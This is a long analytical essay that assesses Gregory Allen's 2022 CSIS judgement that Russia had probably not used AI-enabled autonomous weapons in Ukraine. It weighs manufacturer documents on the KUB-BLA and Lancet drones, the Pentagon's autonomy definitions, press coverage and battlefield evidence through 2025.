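# Gregory Allen's 2022 analysis of Russian AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine

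## The 2022 commentary and the reports it answered

In March 2022, as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine entered its third week, photographs of damaged white drones appeared on Telegram and Twitter. They seemed to show the KUB-BLA, a Russian loitering munition (a drone with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area before diving into a target). The manufacturer had advertised that the drone could recognise objects using artificial intelligence, and news outlets raised the possibility that Russia was using a weapon in Ukraine that could choose its own targets. In May 2022, Gregory C. Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, replied with a short commentary, *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*. He concluded that Russia had probably not used such a weapon so far, but warned that it might if the war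 continued.

Allen was mainly answering WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022), which gave the KUB-BLA drone's wingspan as 1.2 metres and its top speed as 130 kilometres per hour. Soldiers fire it from a portable launcher, and it can fly for 30 minutes before crashing into its target with three kilograms of explosive. ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the arms company Kalashnikov, makes the drone. The Russian state corporation Rostec holds a stake in Kalashnikov. ZALA first demonstrated the drone at a Russian air show in 2019 and claimed in promotional material that it offered "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time".

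The body of the story was cautious. No official source had verified the photographs, and WIRED knew of no evidence that Russia was using the drone widely. The magazine described weapons that might one day decide for themselves whom to kill, but added that it was unclear whether the KUB-BLA had operated "in this way" in Ukraine. Several of the experts it interviewed were sceptical. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that companies talk up the autonomy of their loitering drones when it often amounts to flight corrections on the way to a target that a human operator has identified. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the think tank CNA, doubted that Russia would release an AI-guided drone into so chaotic a battle. He asked how a drone could make sense of what was happening if ground forces with all their information could not. A photograph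 of a wreck can identify the drone's model but not who chose its target, and Zachary Kallenborn, a terrorism researcher, said that outsiders may find it very hard to tell when a weapon has acted with full autonomy.

Allen accepted the caveat but objected that readers who stopped at the headline missed it, and that other outlets, which he did not name, had "irresponsibly" repeated the story without it. A Fortune report from 29 March gives some idea of the coverage. Kahn (2022), *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*, described a KUB-BLA lying on a Kyiv street with its nose crushed and its warhead unexploded, and explained that an operator watches the drone's video feed and chooses when to attack. But the headline presented the use of AI drones in Ukraine as a fact, and a sidebar repeated ZALA's claim that an operator can upload a picture of a target before launch,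 after which the drone finds similar targets autonomously. Kahn did not say whether anyone had used the feature in Ukraine.

Coverage of an earlier case had already dropped qualifiers. According to WIRED, a United Nations report concluded that a drone able to choose its own victims *may* have been used in the Libyan civil war. Kahn wrote that the UN had concluded that a Turkish Kargu 2 *had* attacked autonomously there, which its manufacturer denies.

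Allen was director of strategy and policy at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before he joined CSIS in April 2022 to direct its AI Governance Project, as CSIS (2022) announced. He later became founding director of the institute's Wadhwani AI Center. He announced his departure from CSIS in April 2026 in the institute's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, and now runs a firm called Decision Tree Research, according to his SEMICON Taiwan speaker biography, *Mr. Gregory Allen*.

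### Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled weapons

Whether the KUB-BLA is one of the "killer robots" in the headlines depends on the definition. Allen used the one in Directive 3000.09, the internal policy on autonomy in weapons of the US Defense Department, his former employer. The directive requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with a few exceptions such as the local defence of bases and crewed vehicles. It does not ban these weapons, and it does not bind Russia. Allen had no agreed international definition to use because, as Kahn noted, governments had by then discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than eight years without reaching agreement.

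The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with administrative amendments from 2017, was the version in force in May 2022. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, the system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", even if a supervisor can step in and stop it.

The classification depends mainly on the word "select". The directive's glossary defines target selection as the decision to attack a particular target or a specific group of targets. The department classes a weapon as semi-autonomous so long as a human decides which targets to engage, even if the weapon detects, identifies and tracks objects, points them out to its operator, times the shot, and steers itself through the last stretch of the attack (terminal guidance). This matters for the KUB-BLA because ZALA advertised detection and recognition.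 Even if the claim was entirely true of the drones that fell in Ukraine, they could still have been semi-autonomous weapons, with software that labelled the vehicles on a screen and an operator who picked one.

The Pentagon does not have to treat fire-and-forget weapons as autonomous weapons either. These weapons follow a target that a human has chosen and need no guidance after launch. Allen's examples are two heat-seeking missiles, the Javelin, which soldiers fire at tanks, and the Stinger, which they fire at aircraft. With a Javelin, the gunner picks the tank, and the missile then processes the thermal image, stays locked on the tank and flies itself there. Dozens of armed forces have used missiles of this kind for decades.

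Some fire-and-forget munitions are harder to classify because they lock on only after launch, when the seeker switches on in flight and searches for a target. The department counts these as semi-autonomous as well, provided crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only the targets a human has selected. If a crew fired the same munition towards a road full of mixed traffic, the seeker would in effect choose the target. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the weapon, and inspecting the hardware will not always settle it.

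Allen's example of a weapon that does select its own targets was the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that dates back to the late 1980s. It can circle over a battlefield for hours, searching for enemy radar emissions, and attacks when it finds a radar. People decide where to send it and what type of target it should hunt, but no one picks the individual radar it destroys. The Harpy can do this without modern AI because a fairly simple receiver can recognise a radar's signal, whereas a tank under trees emits no such signal. Allen wrote that some kinds of lethal autonomy don't need advanced AI and require only "a willingness to delegate decisions" to machines.

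Whether a weapon uses AI is a separate question from whether it is autonomous. An AI-enabled weapon uses machine learning for some function, whether or not a person chooses the target. Machine learning here means software that has learned to recognise objects from large numbers of labelled images, its training data. According to Allen, the Javelin does not use modern machine learning and cannot select targets. The Harpy selects targets without machine learning. A weapon can also use machine learning and leave the choice of target to a person. Dagan Lev Ari of the Israeli manufacturer UVision told Kahn that his company was adding AI-based target recognition to its loitering munitions to help the operator decide, and that it did not want the munition "to attack by itself". The Pentagon also distinguishes AI from autonomy. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quoted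 a defence official who said that not all autonomous weapon systems would incorporate AI.

Since Allen's 2022 commentary, the department has revised the directive once, in January 2023, and kept its central test. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version keeps the old definition of an autonomous weapon system but drops the word "human" before "operator". This changes little, because the Department of Defense (2023) defines an operator as a person.

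An addition to the glossary has more bearing on the KUB-BLA. The 2012 text let a semi-autonomous weapon attack "specific target groups" that a human had selected, but didn't define the phrase. The 2023 text limits it to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. ZALA advertised a feature in which the operator uploads a picture and the drone looks for a match. If the drone then waits for the operator's approval, it remains semi-autonomous. If it dives at the first vehicle that resembles the picture, the operator has chosen only a type of target, and the drone is plainly an autonomous weapon under the 2023 wording, though this was open to argument under the 2012 wording still in force in May 2022.

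A memorandum of June 2026, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), orders a further revision of the directive on autonomy in weapons. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, give the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September, but no new text appears to be public as of early December 2026. They want the definition to cover software that assigns targets to a whole force of drones, but would keep the "select and engage" test. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises another difficulty: some weapons are now technically able to operate fully autonomously, and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Whether a Russian drone "is" autonomous is ambiguous in the same way, since the question could be about what the drone can do or what its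 crew lets it do.

### The title, the judgement and the forecast

Allen separated AI from autonomy more strictly in his examples than in the framing of his commentary. The title refers to "AI-enabled weapons", but the conclusion concerns "AI-enabled autonomous weapons", a much narrower class. His quotation of the WIRED caveat has the same slant, because he added a gloss in square brackets to WIRED's phrase "in this way" so that it reads as a reference to AI-enabled autonomous operation.

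The difference affects how evidence is judged. If a Russian crew in April 2022 had flown a drone whose machine-learning software kept its lock on a howitzer that the operator had picked from the video feed, the commentary's title would have been wrong, but its conclusion would have stood. If Russia had launched a copy of the Harpy with no machine learning in it, the weapon would have chosen its own targets, as the campaigners feared, without contradicting the title or the conclusion.

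Allen's argument is also stronger for the narrow claim that the weapon is not autonomous than for the broad claim that it has no AI. If a human selects the target from a video feed, the weapon is not autonomous by the Pentagon's test, even if its software uses AI. Allen based the broad claim on his reading of two Kalashnikov press releases, the difficulty of collecting military training data, and the company's silence about a feature it would have had good reason to advertise. It is fairer to judge him on the narrow claim, since he argued for that one at length.

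Allen concluded in 2022 that there was "little reason to believe" that Russia was using AI-enabled autonomous weapons in Ukraine. He allowed that the KUB-BLA might have received some AI targeting upgrade before the invasion, but he thought it doubtful, and neither WIRED nor anyone else had produced evidence of one.

The forecast was conditional and covered more kinds of weapon than the judgement about 2022. If the war dragged on, Allen wrote, Russia had the intent and probably the means to deploy autonomous weapons, "with or without advanced AI". He expected the pressure to do so to come mainly from jamming of the radio links between drones and their pilots. A radar-hunting drone like the Harpy would count towards this forecast but not towards the judgement about 2022. Allen set no date, and he claimed that Russia had a motive and a likely capability, without predicting that it would field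 such weapons. A Russian drone that chose its own targets in 2025 would support the warning, but refuting the earlier judgement would take evidence of what Russian crews were flying, and how, in the first months of the invasion.

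## What the manufacturer's documents show about the KUB-BLA

Allen had no captured drone to examine in May 2022, so he relied on what the manufacturer had published. In his CSIS commentary, he argued that WIRED's report that the KUB-BLA could identify targets with AI rested on two Kalashnikov press releases. One promotes a recognition system called Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification (AIVI) and never mentions the drone. The other announces the drone, but its description of the targeting could also apply to an operator choosing a target on a video feed. Allen added that a Rostec executive had likened the KUB-BLA to an Israeli drone whose operators choose targets this way. He also argued that Kalashnikov, which had talked openly about its AI projects, was unlikely to keep quiet about AI in a weapon it was trying to sell.

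### The AIVI release

ZALA Aero's *NEW TECHNOLOGY BASED ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AIVI* (2019) describes a set of cameras that film everything beneath an aircraft and onboard software that labels the objects in the picture. ZALA claims that the software can recognise more than a thousand objects at once, and that the system lets a drone monitor 60 times as much area in one flight. The document does not name the KUB-BLA or any other weapon.

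Allen was right about that, but his account of the intended customers doesn't match ZALA's English text. He wrote that the release never mentions military applications and that ZALA marketed the product to industry and agriculture. The English page lists aerial reconnaissance, rescue at sea and on land, searches for people in dense vegetation, and monitoring for fires, illegal dumps and oil spills, but neither industry nor agriculture. It also offers detection of "the required type and class of objects" in towns and forests, which could serve military as well as civilian users. Allen read the Russian-language release, and ZALA last modified the English page in January 2024, so the two texts may differ.

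WIRED attributed to the KUB-BLA's promotional material a phrase about recognising objects by class and type. The phrase probably came from ZALA Aero's description of AIVI in the release, which has almost the same wording: "real-time intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type". That description was about survey cameras and seems to have been misapplied to the KUB-BLA.

The trade site Army Technology went further and stated as fact that the KUB-BLA incorporates AIVI, which "increases the area covered during a single flight by 60 times". That figure makes sense for a drone that photographs forests and flies home, but little sense for a munition that destroys itself when it attacks. Bode and Watts, researchers at the University of Southern Denmark and Royal Holloway, University of London, cited the Army Technology page in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023)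 as an example of a common assertion in English-language coverage. They traced the assertion to the AIVI release and, like Allen, found no mention of the KUB-BLA there.

None of this proves that ZALA kept AIVI out of the KUB-BLA, though the release gives no reason to think the company installed it. ZALA Aero's undated page *Keeping up with the times* presents AIVI as an addition to a drone's existing equipment. The software processes video on board without sending it to a ground station, which would be valuable in a weapon whose radio link the enemy is jamming. ZALA also had time to install it. The company unveiled the KUB-BLA in February 2019 and AIVI that August, and the drone did not complete its state trials until 2021, according to EDR Magazine's *Russia receives improved KUB-BLA loitering munition*.

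### Coordinates or an image

Rostec's *Kalashnikov Concern Created KYB-UAV* (2019) is an English version of the announcement of the drone (KYB is another spelling of KUB). According to its clumsily worded key sentence, the drone delivers its charge to manually set target coordinates "or to the image from the guidance target load". "Target load" looks like a literal translation of the Russian term for a payload, which here would mean the camera. Allen's translation refers to coordinates "acquired from [the sensor] payload targeting image", and Bode and Watts quote a Kalashnikov text with "an image from a target guidance payload".

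Allen took this to mean that an operator watches the drone's video and picks a target from it, as with many precision weapons that contain no advanced AI. Bode and Watts instead took it to suggest that the drone has two modes, one where operators enter coordinates for it to strike and one where they load images of target profiles for it to search for. They could not establish whether, in the image mode, anyone checks the match before the drone attacks. Kahn likewise attributed an image-upload feature to ZALA, but neither release describes one.

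The wording slightly supports Allen's reading. In all three translations the image comes from the payload, whereas an uploaded picture would come from the operator. But this is weak evidence, because it depends on a preposition in a translated press release.

The two readings may also be compatible. Bondar's 2026 CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes how ZALA's reconnaissance and strike drones work together. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects a target. The crew then sends the munition the coordinates and selected imagery, either before launch or as it approaches the target. If KUB-BLA crews did something similar in 2022, they were uploading images, but each image showed a particular target that a person had already chosen. This is conjecture about the early KUB-BLA, because Bondar was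 describing ZALA's practice several years later and notes that only some of its models belong to this network.

The coordinates mode doesn't require the drone to recognise its target, and there are signs that crews relied on it. Bode and Watts cite a report that the drone can "only be used against static targets". EDR Magazine wrote in January 2024 that the KUB probably works mostly in combination with reconnaissance drones, which would supply the coordinates. Rostec's chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, boasted in the announcement that the drone reaches its target even if the target is concealed. The drone could do that by flying to set coordinates, but it would struggle if it had to recognise a concealed vehicle through its camera.

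### The comparison with the Orbiter 1K

Allen also cited as evidence an unnamed Rostec executive's remark that the KUB-BLA is a "domestic analogue" of the Israeli Orbiter 1K. He wrote that the two drones look nearly identical and that the Orbiter's operators select targets directly from its video feed at a ground control station. That would make the KUB-BLA a fire-and-forget weapon.

However, accounts of the Orbiter 1K contradict each other. Bode and Watts quote one report in which the operator flies the drone or monitors its video throughout the mission. They also quote 2015 trade coverage that described the same model as capable of "independently scanning" an area, detecting a target and destroying it. They conclude that the Orbiter may be technically able to attack without human assessment, even though its manufacturer describes it as a weapon with a human in the loop. If the KUB-BLA is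 similar enough to the Orbiter to support inferences about its software, it might have an autonomous mode too.

The KUB-BLA probably doesn't resemble the Orbiter 1K that closely. The Orbiter 1K can fly for two and a half hours and has a range of 100 kilometres, compared with half an hour and about 40 kilometres for the KUB-BLA. An executive who calls one an analogue of the other most likely means that they belong to the same market category. The comparison is the weakest part of Allen's argument, but his conclusion does not depend on it.

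### The case for a killer robot

Zachary Kallenborn drew the opposite conclusion from the evidence. Three days after the first reported sighting of the drone in Kyiv, he wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that analysts "appear to have spotted a killer robot on the battlefield" (Kallenborn, 2022, *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?*). He wrote that, according to the manufacturer, the drone can select and strike targets either from coordinates or autonomously. He told WIRED that the combination of AI and weapons "is here, and it's being used".

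Kallenborn's evidence for the AI was third-hand. He cited Pax, a Dutch peace organisation, which cited Jane's International Defence Review. In this account, a soldier uploads an image and the drone can then perform "real-time recognition and classification of detected objects". The wording is close to that of the AIVI release, and Jane's may have made the same connection as WIRED. But Jane's could instead have heard about the feature from ZALA's staff, in which case Kallenborn had better grounds than Allen allowed.

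Kallenborn's point that outsiders may be unable to tell when a weapon has acted with full autonomy is harder to answer, and it weakens both Allen's case and the press reports. Allen observed that nobody had produced evidence of an AI targeting upgrade, but it is unclear what evidence an outsider could have produced. A drone diving at a parked howitzer looks the same on video whether a soldier or a program chose the target. The lack of evidence therefore supports Allen's cautious wording, but not a flat statement that Russia had not used such weapons.

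Little could be observed, so the experts who doubted the reports argued mostly from what was likely. Michael Horowitz was skeptical of manufacturers in general, while Samuel Bendett pointed to Russia's poorly coordinated air campaign. In WIRED, William Alberque of the International Institute for Strategic Studies cited Ukraine's success with the Turkish TB2, a remotely operated drone, and judged that the Russians were not ready to use anything more sophisticated. Bendett and Alberque were describing the disorder of the first weeks, so their reasoning applies to March 2022 and becomes weaker as the Russian army learns.

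With another year of evidence, Bode and Watts still found it "unclear whether the KUB features AI technology in targeting". They catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found references to AI in only two, the Turkish Kargu-2 and ZALA's other munition, the Lancet-3. They cite Allen on the AIVI release, so their agreement with him is not wholly independent, but they also cite the release itself. They had no motive to play down the danger, since their study calls for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

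Examining the electronics of a wrecked KUB-BLA could narrow the question. Observers posted photographs of unexploded KUB-BLAs in Ukraine on several dates in March 2022, but WIRED, Allen, and Bode and Watts cite no teardown of the drone. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reports a teardown of the Lancet-3 that identified a Jetson module, a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software on board. A similar find in an early KUB-BLA would undermine the broad claim in Allen's title, but it would not show who chose the targets. If investigators found only a simple autopilot and a video transmitter, they could all but rule out on-board recognition.

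### From civilian software to weapons

Allen considered ZALA's civilian AI weak evidence about its weapons. He argued that recognition software needs training data that resemble the conditions of use, and that a company can collect images of pipelines or fields far more easily than images of an enemy's army.

Bondar infers that ZALA's military and civilian drones share the same software architecture. She cites an interview with a Lancet operator who said that in the last stretch of an attack he can switch on an aid called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". She found no military system of that name in open sources, but she did find IRRA, the software on ZALA's civilian drones, which analyses video on board to spot fires, flood boundaries and faults in energy infrastructure.

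The inference is plausible, but the name is weak evidence for it. Ira is the everyday short form of Irina, and soldiers give nicknames to their equipment, so the operator may have been using one. Even if the operator did mean IRRA, companies often use one brand name for different programs. IRRA marks anomalies in a video and sends reports to a ground station, while terminal guidance has to track one object, often a moving one, and steer the aircraft into it. Some of the recognition code could serve both purposes, but Bondar reports no comparison of the software or processors that would show this.

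There is better evidence that ZALA's engineers move machine vision between product lines. ZALA Aero's *ZALA successfully tested a collision avoidance system for civilian UAVs* describes obstacle-avoidance technology that ZALA adapted for civilian aircraft after manufacturers had used it mainly on strike and reconnaissance drones. The technology went from military to civilian use, the reverse of what Bondar proposes for IRRA, but the transfer makes a strict separation between the company's military and civilian work hard to believe.

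Allen and Bondar can both be largely right, because a company can reuse a program without having the images to train it for a new task. Bondar thinks that ZALA retrained the Lancet's neural networks on larger and better datasets, and infers that these covered many kinds of Ukrainian and Western equipment. In early 2022 ZALA may well have had suitable software but few such images. Bondar also concludes that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers have integrated AI most successfully, partly because they have more data and more chances to test. This counts against Allen's general discounting of civilian AI. But her evidence concerns the Lancet four years into the war, and does not show what was inside the KUB-BLAs that fell on Kyiv.

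### The argument from silence

Rostec's 2019 announcement calls the KUB-BLA one of Kalashnikov's "intellectual weapons", presumably meaning intelligent ones, but does not mention AI, neural networks or object recognition. Allen thought this omission was telling because Kalashnikov had spoken openly of seeking a "fully automated combat module" based on neural networks, was promoting the KUB-BLA to Russian and foreign customers, and had bragged about the drone's use in Ukraine.

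This kind of argument works only if the company would have advertised the feature if it existed. Kronshtadt, another Russian drone maker, advertised a capability it may never have delivered. Bondar recounts that in 2021 the company presented a combat drone called Grom that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller aircraft and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2023 Kronshtadt announced a partnership with another manufacturer to develop software for controlling swarms, which Bondar takes as a sign that its own efforts had failed. At an arms show in 2024 it displayed only a revised airframe. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had fielded these swarms, and the Ukrainian soldiers CSIS spoke to could not confirm any use of them.

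Kronshtadt's record is a reason to doubt Russian manufacturers when they advertise autonomy. It also supports Allen's argument, because when companies promote capabilities they do not have, it would be odd for one to hide a capability that works. The comparison is imperfect, since Kronshtadt depended heavily on state contracts and had more need to impress officials than ZALA, which also sells to civilian customers.

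Wartime secrecy is the more serious objection. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reported that Russia has become "increasingly silent" about its work on AI since 2022. Bondar notes that ZALA discloses little about its military AI and describes improvements only in broad terms. If ZALA had added target recognition to the KUB-BLA just before or soon after the invasion, the company might well not have announced it.

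Kalashnikov, however, still advertises AI, including in a munition meant for the current war. In February 2026 it promoted an AI system that helps a reconnaissance drone dodge attacking drones (www1.ru, *Kalashnikov Equipped the SKAT 350 M Drone with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Russia Shows Off AI-Enabled KUB-2-2E Attack Drone for Export* (Khomenko, 2026) described an upgraded export model of the KUB as AI-enabled. In August, *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition 'soon to appear on frontline'* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that the company claims an "AI-supported homing seeker" for the larger Kub-10ME, and that its chief executive said the weapon would soon reach the front in Ukraine.

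ZALA was already advertising AIVI as artificial intelligence in 2019, six months after the KUB-BLA's debut, even if AI is a stronger selling point in 2026. When the drone received export clearance in early 2022, the marketing material that Bode and Watts quote stressed its "successful experience of combat use". The lack of any mention of AI targeting is therefore fairly good evidence that the KUB-BLA on sale before the invasion didn't have it. It is much weaker evidence against a late upgrade, a possibility Allen left open.

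## Allen's forecast, tested by footage and testimony

Allen thought that if Russia started using autonomous weapons, the one to watch was the Lancet, ZALA's other loitering munition. In his CSIS commentary, he quoted Kalashnikov's claim that the Lancet was "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". A Rostec executive had compared it to the Israeli Harop, a more modern relative of the radar-hunting Harpy. Russian forces had already flown the Lancet in Syria under remote control, but nobody had confirmed its use in Ukraine when Allen wrote in May 2022. He expected that once the Lancet arrived there, Russia would be tempted to use its autonomous mode if it worked as advertised.

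### Allen's reasons

Allen's main technical doubt about Russian AI was the shortage of training data, and he expected the war to ease that shortage. Western weapons arriving in Ukraine gave Russia its best opportunity so far to film NATO equipment in combat. Allen quoted an unnamed military source who had told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that reconnaissance and reconnaissance-strike drones would receive a digital catalogue of optical and infrared images of this equipment. Using neural networks, a drone would recognise a vehicle even if it was visible for only a few seconds or partly hidden.

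The source described a reconnaissance drone that would use onboard software to map enemy positions and send the map to a command post, where officers would presumably decide what to attack. A munition could use similar software to pick its own target, so the interview supports Allen's view that Russia was acquiring the means to build such a weapon. But in the passage he quoted, the source didn't mention any plan to remove people from the decision.

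Remotely piloted drones had done better in Ukraine than most analysts had predicted, and Allen assumed that their success would provoke countermeasures. The obvious weak point was the high-bandwidth radio link that carries a drone's video to its pilot. As both sides jammed these links more widely, Russia would want drones that could operate without them.

Allen saw little reason to doubt that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons if he thought they would give Russia a military edge. He cited Russia's obstruction of years of UN expert talks on autonomous weapons, its attacks on homes and hospitals, and its heavy losses of soldiers. Technology workers were leaving Russia and sanctions had cut its supply of computer chips, but Allen thought these problems would hold back advanced AI more than autonomy itself.

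### The Lancet in Ukraine

Soon after Allen's forecast, on 8 June 2022, Rostec said that Russian forces were using the Lancet "intensively" in Ukraine alongside the KUB, according to TASS's *Kamikaze drones successfully used in Russia’s special operation in Ukraine*. Rostec called the Lancet "highly autonomous" and said that its optical system helped it find and destroy a target independently. The same report mentions a television channel that transmits images of the target, which would let a person watch the attack and perhaps direct it.

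Footage of two Lancet attacks circulated online around 20 July, giving independent observers something to examine. EurAsian Times described it as apparently the war's first footage from such a drone's own camera. In both attacks the Lancet observed its target from a distance and then closed in, while a second drone filmed the strike from above.

Crews normally knew which target they wanted to hit before they launched a Lancet, so little target selection was left to the weapon. Oryx (2022), a site that documents equipment losses from photographs and video, found that use of the Lancet increased from October 2022, and described attacks that began when a reconnaissance drone located a suitable target. The Kyiv Independent reported the same sequence, with Orlan-10 and SuperCam drones finding the target before a crew launched the Lancet from a catapult.

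According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russian forces began using machine vision on the Lancet-3 in the middle or second half of 2023. The drone stores an image of its target and keeps following the target even if it moves. Some videos from around the end of 2023 showed the words "Target Locked" and a box around the target. At about the same time, Russia began deploying an upgraded Lancet called Izdeliye 53, which could reportedly choose its own targets from preset categories. A weapon that did this would be autonomous under the Pentagon's 2023 definition.

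The software did not work reliably. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In February, David Hambling, who writes about drones for Forbes, noted that the "Target Locked" label and the box had been missing from Lancet videos for about two weeks. He concluded that Russia had introduced automatic target recognition too early and then withdrawn it.

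Freedberg (2024) reported other specialists' views of this theory in *The revolution that wasn't*. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already described the Lancet's advertised autonomy as "unverified", and she and two other drone experts found Hambling's explanation probable. Alexander Kott, former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, thought the analysis looked about right but had seen no independent confirmation. Breaking Defense, which published the article, pointed out that confirming the theory would take Russian military documents or the drone's code. The Russians could also have kept the software and removed the label from the videos they released.

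ZALA seems to have kept improving the Lancet. Bondar relays reports, many of them from Russian media, that the modernised version has better sensors and retrained neural networks, and can now aim at particular weak points on a vehicle, even in bad weather. She interprets this as a move towards "supervised autonomy", in which AI plays a decisive role once an attack has begun. These improvements would make the Lancet more accurate, but none requires it to choose its own target.

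In June 2025, ZALA publicised a more difficult strike. TASS's *Russia uses Lancet loitering munition in protecting Crimea, destroying unmanned boats* reported the company's claim that a Lancet had disabled a Magura V7, a Ukrainian sea drone armed with two anti-aircraft missiles. Fast boats are hard to track, so a hit under the Lancet's own guidance would have been impressive. Ukrainian technical specialists who spoke to CSIS doubted that the Lancet had guided itself. They thought its manoeuvres in the video were hard to reconcile with an onboard algorithm and looked more like an operator steering it all the way to the target.

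### What a strike video can show

The debris-pile video is probably the best evidence that software was steering a Lancet in its final seconds, since a pilot with a clear picture would be unlikely to turn away from a vehicle to hit rubble. Tracking software compares each new frame with a stored image, and it can lock onto the wrong object if the view changes quickly. But older trackers that follow contrast or shape without machine learning can make the same mistake, so the footage doesn't establish that the weapon was AI-enabled, let alone autonomous.

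Viewers also can't tell from a box on the screen who or what put it there. An operator may have drawn it around a tank or approved the software's suggestion, or the software may have picked the tank without anyone's approval. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the drone's logs or code, or a recording of what the operator did at the controls.

Published footage is also a skewed sample. A Lancet normally sends its camera video to the ground by radio, so most of that video comes from attacks in which the link worked and a person could have been in control. If jamming cuts the link and the drone continues on its own, the feed stops, and the only record may be a distant view from another aircraft. The attacks that would best test Allen's forecast are therefore the least likely to appear on video. Russian channels also have little reason to publish failures.

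For the same reasons, the Magura video proves little. The Ukrainian specialists inferred from the shape of the flight path that an operator was steering the Lancet, and a flight path is weaker evidence than a log file. Even if they were wrong and the Lancet guided itself in the last few seconds, an operator may still have selected the boat. ZALA credited the hit to a "reconnaissance and strike system", which suggests that another drone found the target first.

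### Jamming and training data

Allen was right about the pressure from jamming. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Ukraine turned to machine vision because Russian jamming was cutting off drones before they reached their targets. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation, which includes steering through the last stretch of an attack, raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

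Even with terminal guidance, the operator needs a working link until the drone is close enough to lock on. A Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line rather than beside likely targets, so pilots had trouble keeping contact from the moment of launch. Software that follows a target chosen by a person can overcome jamming near the target, but a drone that loses its pilot soon after launch has to find a target by itself. Jamming along the front line therefore creates a demand for real autonomy.

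It therefore matters how early a drone can lock on, and the testimony conflicts. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions. But a Ukrainian developer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. He called the technology "raw" and said the drones had trouble following moving targets. The two accounts may refer to different cameras and aircraft. CSIS also relied partly on interviews with manufacturers, who have an interest in quoting their best results.

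Both armies also found a way around jamming that Allen did not mention. From mid-2024, Russian forces increasingly used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands, leaving no radio signal to jam. The drones were simple enough to produce in quantity, and Ukraine was soon hurrying to catch up. The cable kept the pilot in control until impact, which reduced the incentive for autonomy that Allen described. That incentive remains for longer flights because, as Bondar notes, long cables add weight, reduce the payload and limit endurance.

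Training data may have been less of an obstacle than Allen thought, at least for narrow tasks. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets drawn from their own combat footage, social media and defence ministry material. The models run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly as conditions change. Russian companies could presumably do much the same with footage of Western equipment, including video of howitzers sent back by Lancets.

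Russia was less well organised to collect such footage across its army. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that Russia would need a large shared system for storing and analysing data from the front if it wanted to train drones to distinguish targets systematically. Ukraine already had one in Delta, its software for combining reports from drones, satellites and ground units. Russia's weaker organisation is a reason to doubt that the catalogue described to RIA Novosti could have worked as promised in 2022, since its images would have needed constant updating.

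At least one Russian company has tried to build a system for this. Kronshtadt, whose swarms never materialised, offers Mushtra-E, which takes in images from a customer's own drones, retrains the recognition software and sends it back to the aircraft. Kronshtadt developed it with a state aviation institute that also maintains a database for training neural networks. Mushtra-E may have no connection with the RIA catalogue, but it addresses the same need, and one version is meant for units in the field. Given Kronshtadt's record, the fact that it offers Mushtra-E is poor evidence that Russian crews use it.

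### The assessments of 2025

In 2025, Allen's own institute, CSIS, seemed to contradict his forecast when it concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because AI was not good enough. Drones could navigate, recognise objects or follow a target without a person's help, but they typically did not find, select and attack one entirely on their own.

The verdict is weaker evidence against Allen than it sounds. CSIS defined autonomy as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. This is stricter than the Pentagon's "select and engage" test, which a weapon like the Harpy could pass while failing CSIS's. The study was also about Ukraine's drones, and its interviewees were Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who were not in the best position to know what Russian software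 could do.

The Institute for the Study of War made a narrower claim on 2 June 2025, that neither side had yet used AI drones "at scale". In most of the Russian systems it described, a person still chose the target. The Tyuvik, a light attack drone that had just entered serial production, could fly its attack without a pilot's signal, but its operators designated the target beforehand. Ukraine's purchases were also small relative to its drone production. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

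But the Institute also relayed Ukrainian reports of a new Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six, selected its own targets and struck without an operator's approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day. The Institute could treat this as testing and still correctly say that AI drones were not yet in use at scale, but Allen's warning did not depend on scale. If the reports were accurate, Russia was using autonomous weapons in Ukraine by May 2025, three years after his analysis.

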